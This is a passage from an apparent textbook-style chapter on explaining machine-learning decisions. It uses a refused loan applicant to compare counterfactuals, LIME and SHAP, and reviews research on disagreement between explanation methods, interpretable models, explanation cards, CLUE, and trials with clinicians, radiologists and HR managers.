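4. Repeat from other starting points and keep the nearest record. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

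Suppose each extra $1,000 in her account lowers her refusal score by 0.06, and the median absolute deviation is $10,000 for both balance and income. With λ = 2.5, the penalty for missing the target is so weak that the total is lowest at a balance of about $8,400, where her score is 0.63 and the bank would still refuse her. With λ = 25 the total is lowest at about $13,400, and with λ = 250 at about $13,900. As λ grows further, this balance approaches $14,000, so the bank advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000.

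The advice depends on the distance measure as well as on the model. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income would lower her score by 0.04, so that an income of $65,000 would also get her the loan. This change in income has a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5, compared with 1 for the change in her balance. If incomes varied twice as much among the bank's customers, the income change would have a distance of 0.75, and the bank would advise her to earn more. Neither distance accounts for how hard it would be for her to save $10,000 or find a better-paid job.

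Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although such averages normally run from 0 to about 4. With the suggested measure, the search changed the exam score but not the earlier grades. It also changed the race of both black students among the five examples to white.

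Counterfactuals also differ from the principal reasons that US lenders must give. Barocas and colleagues observe that a counterfactual shows where an applicant fell just short, which she might be able to fix, while the methods suggested for finding principal reasons identify the features on which she fell furthest short. An applicant who receives only a counterfactual may therefore never learn what counted most against her.

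### What the applicant still can't tell

For the same refusal, the three methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features raise or lower the score for applicants like her? | Low balance +0.50, low income +0.30 |
| SHAP | How much did each feature add to a typical borrower's score to reach hers? | Low balance +0.45, low income +0.25 |
| Counterfactual | Which nearby record would have got the loan? | The same record with a balance of $14,000 |

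None of these answers shows whether the prediction is right, because the methods describe only the model's score. Explanations can still help readers who know the subject notice mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", and 99% of the training posts that contained "Posting" were about atheism. These words plainly have nothing to do with religion. How heavily a balance of $4,000 should count against a borrower is much less obvious, and the bank would need repayment records to find out.

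It is also uncertain whether acting on an explanation would help her. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attributions describe associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Counterfactuals look more like instructions, but they assume that she can change one feature while the rest stay the same. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers both income and time in the current job. If the lender advises a borrower to earn more and he changes jobs to do so, his time in the job goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a pay rise instead, both features improve, and a smaller rise than the lender suggested may be enough.

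The loan applicant may need two years to save $10,000. She would be 34 by then, and the bank may have replaced its model. Even if she gets the loan, the extra savings may not have made her more likely to repay it.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave causal models out, partly because they are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that a counterfactual can help someone check her data without any causal knowledge. If the bank advises the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000 and she already has $15,000, she knows that the bank's record of her balance is wrong.

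Local explanations reveal least about how the model treats other people. The law school counterfactuals are evidence that the network used race, because the nearest solution included changing race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way to reach a different result. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

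An account of the whole algorithm would give the applicant the model's four scores and the bank's limit of 0.3. She could use these to calculate both SHAP values, see that a low balance and a low income are worse together, and predict the decision for a friend with a higher income. She can't recover the four scores from the SHAP values of 0.45 and 0.25. But with hundreds of features, the full account would be far too long for her to use, and a local explanation might be all she could absorb.

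*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares local approximations to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. An applicant who receives two numbers or a target balance usually doesn't know where the explanation fails, unless the bank also states where it holds.

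The bank could add more counterfactuals, or let her try changes and see the results. Barocas and colleagues note that either would make the explanations more useful, but that enough explanations would reveal the model. A bank that chose local explanations to protect its secrets therefore has a reason to give her only a few.

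## Where explanations of single predictions mislead

LIME and SHAP explained why the applicant was refused slightly differently, but both ranked her low balance above her low income. Explanations from different methods often differ much more than that. Even when they match, they may show nothing about how the model would treat anyone else, or the same applicant once her circumstances change.

### Methods that disagree

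Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or showed a feature pushing the prediction in opposite directions. One had seen two methods differ on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against a loan refusal. Nearly all the interviewees considered the raw numbers incomparable, so they didn't count differences like 0.50 against 0.45.

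The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Suppose one method ranks the top three features as balance, income and age, and another ranks them as income, balance and debts. The lists share two of the three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as a feature changes. The methods disagreed more on loan applicants, described by 20 features, than on criminal defendants, described by seven. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

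Two methods can disagree and both be accurate. In the earlier example, each extra $1,000 in the applicant's account lowers her refusal score by 0.06, and each extra $1,000 of income lowers it by 0.04. A plain gradient method outputs these rates, so it ranks balance first. Another method in the comparison multiplies each rate by the applicant's own figure. This gives 0.24 for her balance of $4,000 and 2.0 for her income of $50,000, so it ranks income first. Both results are accurate, but an applicant who reads only that income was "the most important factor" can't tell what the bank measured.

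The data scientists had no good way to choose. In a separate survey, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with their own intuition (32%). Of the 14 who had faced this problem at work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no solution. Choosing by intuition is risky because it discards surprising explanations that might reveal a fault in the model.

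*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, when they train a model, how much explanation methods disagree about it. This would spare staff an awkward choice between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still give an applicant a false idea of how the bank decides.

Attributions can also change sharply between similar people. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict heart disease. They compared one patient with the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP value for age was positive for some and negative for others, even among patients of nearly the same age. A doctor who saw only one patient's value could not notice this.

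All of this can happen when the provider is honest, and a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations to make an objectionable model look harmless.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that these problems have a common cause, which is that a local explanation contains too little information to pin down a complicated function. They ask what a recipient can deduce from an explanation that she couldn't already deduce from the decision. For the loan applicant, their definition works like this:

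1. She knows what type of model the bank uses, such as a decision tree. Call the set of all such functions F.
2. She learns her score, which leaves only the functions in F that would give her that score.
3. She receives an explanation, which leaves only the functions that would also give her that explanation.
4. Someone picks n other people at random and lists every combination of scores that the remaining functions could give them, first without the explanation and then with it.

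The explanation is informative if there is some chance of picking people for whom the second list is shorter. In symbols, with S for the people picked, the condition is

Pr( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0.

This requirement is very weak, because an explanation can meet it by ruling out one odd combination of scores for one possible group of people. If an explanation fails it, the applicant can deduce nothing about how the model treats such a group beyond what her own score already implied.

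Common methods fail whenever F contains sufficiently complicated functions. The results for decision trees depend on the tree's depth, which is the largest number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach an answer. The table also includes anchors, each of which pairs a rule such as "balance below $5,000" with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
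|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep they are | Functions whose steepness can also change only gradually |
| SHAP (marginal version) | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any of these functions if no closer record would have succeeded |

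The proof for counterfactuals is the easiest to follow. The bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with $14,000. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so some function approves her at $14,000 and gives any other list of people any scores. That function might approve her only within a few cents of $14,000. Further explanations don't help, because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy any finite number of them in the same way.

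With extra knowledge, the applicant can deduce more. Suppose she knows that her refusal score would be 0.24 at a balance of $14,000, that the limit is 0.3, and that the score never changes by more than 0.06 per $1,000. She can then deduce that any balance within $1,000 of $14,000 would also succeed. If the bank instead guaranteed that no closer record would have got the loan, she would know, by the distance measure in the earlier example, that a pay rise of less than $10,000 would not have been enough by itself. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods do not provide this guarantee.

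The theorem covers only data in tables. It assumes that features vary continuously, so that two random people almost never share an exact value, but banks record ages in whole years. For functions that are constant on each cell of a finite grid, the paper proves that SHAP is informative, but the proof uses a sample with at least one person in every cell. With 63 ages, 200 income levels and 200 balance levels, such a sample would need at least 2.5 million people, so the exception does little to help an applicant.

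A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only what she can deduce with certainty. Few banks would end up with a model that approves $14,000 and refuses $14,001, so she might reasonably think the advice probably holds for slightly larger balances. The paper leaves such probabilistic reasoning to future research. Explanations may still be useful as evidence, but the result shows that their value depends on assumptions about the model that the recipient usually can't check.

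### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018) argues more radically, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes work instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched the model in every case, she reasons, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the recipient doesn't know which ones.

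This argument applies better to LIME than to counterfactuals. The advice about $14,000 is exactly right for the record it describes, but it is limited to that record.

Rudin adds that a formula can imitate a model while relying on features the model never uses. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so it could have stood in for them in the formula. The formula therefore couldn't establish what COMPAS takes into account, though this doesn't prove that COMPAS is fair.

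Complexity also causes clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. If it needed only three, about 3% would.

As an alternative, Rudin presents a complete model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

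- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS finds the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Rudin reports that this list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same county's data. The list gives a defendant functional transparency in Creel's full sense. He can see which rule applied to him, check his age and record, and object to being judged by his age and sex.

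Rudin argues that simple and complex models usually differ little in accuracy on tables of meaningful features, which is what most lenders have. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images, where the raw data are pixels. The results from the models that Krishna and colleagues trained for their comparison are consistent with this. On the German loan data, logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) was right 74% of the time, a random forest 75% and a neural network 70%. With only 200 test applicants, chance could explain these gaps. A bank with millions of records might find a larger gap, and even one percentage point could be worth a lot of money to it.

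Rudin replies that readable models also help people improve their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her experience makes this informative, but it is not a systematic survey.

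Interpretable models needn't be short. A bank could refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments". It would need to show a refused applicant only the condition she met, and that explanation would be exact. But if she met four conditions, the bank would need to show her all four, or she might fix one and be refused again.

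Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a company can't easily charge for a model that fits on an index card. Rudin sees policy as the only solution. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both proposals depend on how hard someone looks for a good interpretable model. A company that sells a black box has little reason to look hard, although Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make companies take some care.

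Even critics of post-hoc explanations accept them for finding faults. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise consider local approximations useful to experts who are building or debugging a system. Developers can test an explanation by removing the suspicious word and running the model again, but an applicant refused by a bank can't test the explanation she receives because she can't run the bank's model.

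### When the explanation shifts the blame

A misleading explanation can also change who seems responsible for the outcome. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations give people a false sense of control over decisions about them. Others may then hold those people responsible for the result. People may also blame a system that appears to give reasons, which draws attention away from its designers. The paper warns that companies could exploit both effects.

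If the applicant saves $10,000 as the bank advised, the bank may still refuse her because she is now 34. This second refusal can look like her own failure, even though she followed the only advice she received and the bank chose that advice, the model and the threshold.

This argument is philosophical and legal, and its evidence mostly concerns how readily people blame machines. It also doesn't apply to every explanation, because sound advice that a person can follow does give her some control. The argument is strongest when the advice is unreliable or impossible to follow, and the provider can find out whether it is reliable far more easily than she can.

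### Three assumptions about a piece of advice

With explanation cards, the provider does that work. A card is an ordinary post-hoc explanation accompanied by a statement of where the explanation holds and what the reader may conclude from it. It combines the three approaches to functional transparency by describing part of the decision function, indicating how far to rely on the explanation, and putting both in words designed for the reader.

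Günther and colleagues first consider how the 32-year-old applicant is likely to act on the bank's advice. She might raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan relies on the first two assumptions below, and she may well make the third too. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how they could fail in a complex model.

| Assumption | What she believes | How it could fail |
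|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More than $14,000 is also enough | The bank approves $14,000 but refuses $16,000 |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still holds if her age and income change a little | The bank approves her at 32 but refuses her at 34 |
| Stability around her own case | Similar applicants need to make a similar change | A 33-year-old with the same figures needs another $20,000 |

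Such failures occur in real models. The researchers trained a random forest of 20 trees on US census data to predict who had a high income. For one person, the changes suggested in the counterfactual included working longer hours, but working even longer than suggested reversed the favourable prediction, as did other small changes. A single decision tree trained on the same data satisfied all three assumptions in the region they plotted. The person receiving the advice can't tell which kind of model produced it.

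The formal definitions use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a box in which every record gets the loan. It is stable around the applicant if her actual record lies inside a box in which everyone is refused but would be approved after making the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that either property makes a counterfactual informative, even for arbitrary continuous functions.

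Monotonicity isn't enough by itself. It might guarantee a loan only to people aged exactly 32 with an income of exactly $50,000 and a balance above $14,000, and under the theorem's assumptions a random sample will almost never include such a person.

### The card for a loan applicant

The paper's example uses the South German Credit dataset, which records loans from the time of the Deutschmark (DM). The model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual advises opening a savings account and putting in 100 DM. The card adds three things:

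- The advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- The model refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice. They are people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

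These statements are easy to derive from a decision tree. Each question in the tree limits one feature, so every final answer covers a box, or a range of values for each feature. Suppose a bank's tree refuses people under 40 with less than $14,000 and lends to those with $14,000 or more. Advice to save another $10,000 works if it brings the applicant into the second box. To find who else could follow it, the bank moves the second box down by $10,000 and looks at where it overlaps the first. The advice works for anyone under 40 with at least $4,000 but less than $14,000. Someone with $3,000 would reach only $13,000 and still be refused.

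The card can also expose a questionable rule. An applicant who reads it might well ask why opening a checking account should put her loan at risk. She would not have thought to ask this if she had read only the advice about savings.

The researchers chose decision trees partly because their boxes are easy to extract, but a lender with a small tree could simply publish it, as Rudin would prefer. Cards would be most useful for models too complicated to publish, where a reliable box is harder to find and may be tiny, though a card would at least show its size. A card can't help an applicant if the bank replaces the model while she is saving.

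### The card for a doctor

The second card explains SHAP values to a doctor who uses a model to detect heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the value for age is −0.22, and for a 53-year-old it is about zero. These values don't show that the first patient's predicted risk would rise if he were older, though the doctor might conclude that it would. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age across a group of similar patients, but one patient's predicted risk falls when the researchers increase his age and keep everything else the same. When his age changes, the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can change too.

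The doctor's reading is exactly right only for an additive model, one that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly so for a group of similar patients. The card therefore plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and fits a line through them. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in prediction that varying age produces for any of these patients. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction if the dotted lines are close together, but the card warns against doing so if they are far apart.

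The dotted lines come from patients in the data, so another patient in the same range could fall outside them. The card is also much harder to read than the one for loans, as the paper acknowledges.

### The legal argument, the costs and the missing tests

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act by helping the organisation using a system to interpret its output and understand its limits. That organisation could also use the cards to write the explanations that affected people are entitled to under Article 86. The proposal is reasonable, but neither article mentions cards. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that companies will follow in practice, and a card's value as proof of compliance may depend on what they require.

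The burden falls mainly on providers, who have to examine the model around every case they explain and design a separate card for each method, purpose and audience. Text templates can automate much of the writing. Cards also reveal more of the model than a counterfactual alone does, which some lenders will resist. Recipients have to read four paragraphs where they might have read one.

The paper reports no user study, leaving that to future research, but it cites earlier work in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they covered a whole region. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people the bare advice and others the card, then asking both groups whether a 34-year-old with $16,000 would get the loan. People with the card should make fewer mistakes and should more often recognise that they can't know the answer when the card doesn't settle it.

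### How certain is an explanation?

A card states where an explanation holds, but the explanation may still be uncertain because of random sampling and the choice of method. LIME and SHAP usually work from random samples, so two runs can give different attributions for the same applicant. Krishna and colleagues mention BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions that model this kind of uncertainty. A bank could use such a method to report that the applicant's low balance added between 0.40 and 0.50 to her score. More samples would narrow the range, but they wouldn't settle which method to use. Krishna and colleagues ran their methods until the results stopped changing, or used very large samples, and still found strong disagreement between the methods.

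Explanations can also mislead when the model is uncertain. If a bank trains four models and they disagree about an applicant, an explanation of her score depends partly on which model the bank uses. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations of uncertain predictions reflect accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, more than explanations of confident predictions do. It suggests that when a model is uncertain, the provider should explain the uncertainty instead of the prediction.

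Their method, CLUE, looks for the smallest realistic change to a record that would make the model confident:

1. Train a second model that converts short codes into realistic records.
2. Start from the code for the applicant's own record, x₀.
3. Adjust the code z to minimise H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀), where x(z) is the record that the code produces, H is the model's uncertainty about that record and d is its distance from the original.
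4. Compare the final record with the original. The features that changed most are the likely sources of the uncertainty.

The second model keeps the search from returning nonsense, such as an applicant aged −10. For the 19-year-old whose bank has lent almost entirely to people over 30, CLUE might return a similar applicant aged 31. A loan officer would then know that the applicant's age was the problem, and the bank would know which borrowers it needs more data about.

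Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. Forty graduate students in machine learning saw one record the model was uncertain about and one it was confident about, then judged whether it would be confident about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the confident example, 62% when another person had chosen it, 62% when it was random, and 53% when it came from a simple gradient method. The difference is large, but the participants were specialists, and the experiment didn't test whether CLUE leads to better decisions.

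In lending, CLUE's explanation of a model's uncertainty can't replace an explanation of the prediction, because a refused applicant still needs to know why the bank refused her. CLUE is more useful as an addition. It also can't find uncertainty that the model's own estimate misses, as when several models agree on the same wrong answer.

A single CLUE has the same weakness as a single counterfactual. It shows one record about which the model is confident, but not how far that confidence extends. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) partly addresses this with one method that finds several different CLUEs for the same case and another that summarises the sources of uncertainty across a model. The summary could help a bank decide which kinds of applicant to refer for human review.

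## Trials of explanations in medicine and other high-stakes work

An explanation with known faults could still be worth giving if it helped people make better decisions, for example by helping a doctor notice that a model has misread an X-ray. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, usually by comparing clinicians who see only a model's prediction with clinicians who also see an explanation.

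Trials of AI explanations measure outcomes that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or how helpful they find it, and trust is how much confidence they place in the model. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Doctors can like an explanation and trust the model more but still make just as many mistakes.

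### A model with a planted fault

In 2023, before their experiment on abstention, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial of explanations in the medical journal JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

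The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, and for the other three the researchers had deliberately trained it to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the X-ray on which the model based its prediction.

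Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The model changed their accuracy by these amounts:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians lost 2.3 points less when they saw heatmaps, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out that heatmaps undo more than half of the damage, and it doesn't show that they add to it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss with heatmaps while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive, but clinicians lost more without them.

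In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the heatmaps showed the biased model relying entirely on parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the illness. For patients over 80, a heatmap might highlight signs of low bone density. Her team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction.

Malcom and Smith report Jabbour's explanation that a heatmap can help a clinician only if she understands what it shows. She has to know that the colours mark what the model based its prediction on, realise that bone density isn't evidence of pneumonia, conclude that the prediction is worthless for this patient, and then make the diagnosis herself. If she assumes the colours are merely imprecise, she may keep trusting the model.

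The heatmap also did not show the rule the model was following. A sentence such as "This model rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80" would have described the fault directly and given clinicians some functional transparency. The trial did not test such a statement, so its result is stronger evidence against heatmaps than against explaining a model's overall behaviour.

### When persuasion looks like help

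Earlier experiments often found that explanations improved people's accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In another study, on loan defaults, people with AI help closed about 68% of the gap between their unaided performance and the model's.

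Under those conditions, an explanation can raise accuracy just by being persuasive. Suppose it convinces people to accept the AI's answer in 100 cases they would otherwise have decided themselves. At the hotel study's rates, they would get about 87 right instead of 51, even if the explanation didn't help them judge which answers to trust. If people and the AI were equally accurate, the same persuasion would not raise accuracy.

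Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Each condition had about 100 participants. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation that either highlighted words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

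People working with the AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. For beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of its top answer were right 88% of the time. Explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but for beer reviews and logic questions it also made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a person were no better on average.

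Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to be sceptical. The experiment shows why a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that people have learned to judge a model's advice, although the participants were not professionals deciding about patients or borrowers.

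*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will score higher on appropriate reliance even if they are no better at detecting its errors.

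### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

People with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat the better of the two when that was the people (g = 0.46), but fell short of it when that was the AI (g = −0.54). For instance, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI.

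Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well the human-AI combination performed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention to other questions, such as which parts of a task to give to the AI. That suggestion may be too strong, because the analysis compared different experiments, whose tasks and participants varied enormously, and the average effect can be near zero even if explanations help in some settings and harm in others.

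Research on clinicians suggests that the effect of explanations varies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 healthcare professionals. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

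Such a count weights small and large studies equally, so it can't show the average size of the effect. Most of the studies also differed from ordinary practice. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers controlled the advice themselves instead of using a working AI.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The last increase was not statistically significant. They read the scans under the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

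### Written reasons and cited sources

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in different formats:

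| GPT-4's advice | Gain over unaided radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, briefly justified | 2.5 points | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

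Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists in that group did 7.2 points better than those who received only a diagnosis, although the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. This fits the comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but not the comparison with a bare diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only a diagnosis. These rates are also based on very few cases, because GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses out of 20 when it reasoned step by step.

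Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason. The reasoning group kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where the format mattered most. The trial is good evidence that this form of advice helped, but weaker evidence that the explanation was the reason. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

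A system can also cite its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then read the assistant's answer and sources and rated whether each source supported that answer. They could then change their own answer.

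Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they treated the advice depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

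Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive source, and 66% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The researchers did not randomly vary the sources, so these figures don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. No group saw the answers without sources, so the overall gain of nearly 12 points could also have come from the answers alone.

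### Hiring and welfare

In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), Kalff and Simbeck showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Each manager first saw a version without explanations, then one that added the important features, counterfactuals or the model's general ranking criteria. They rated each version for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and judged five statements about what it showed.

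All three explanations raised the ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they mostly did not improve understanding. The list of important features helped only managers who considered themselves highly knowledgeable about AI, and that group had started with unusually low scores. Counterfactuals lowered the average score of the least knowledgeable managers from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5.

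The ranking criteria lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points at every level of knowledge. This is awkward for functional transparency, because the criteria were the only explanation that described the model as a whole. Fatigue may account for some of the drop, since everyone saw the unexplained dashboard first. The managers also made no hiring decisions, so the study can't show whether explanations would have helped them choose better candidates. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that people understand a global explanation just because they rate it highly.

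An explanation can also make people more confident when it repeats what they already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment in a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors at six job centres saw a model's estimate of whether a newly unemployed person had a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values. All the counsellors could keep or change the estimate, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

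The researchers used the counsellors' assessments to infer which features the counsellors considered important, such as age or receiving a social integration subsidy. They compared cases in which at least four of the features shown matched these beliefs with cases in which none did. The difference in confidence between these two groups of cases was 0.28 points larger at the centres that displayed explanations.

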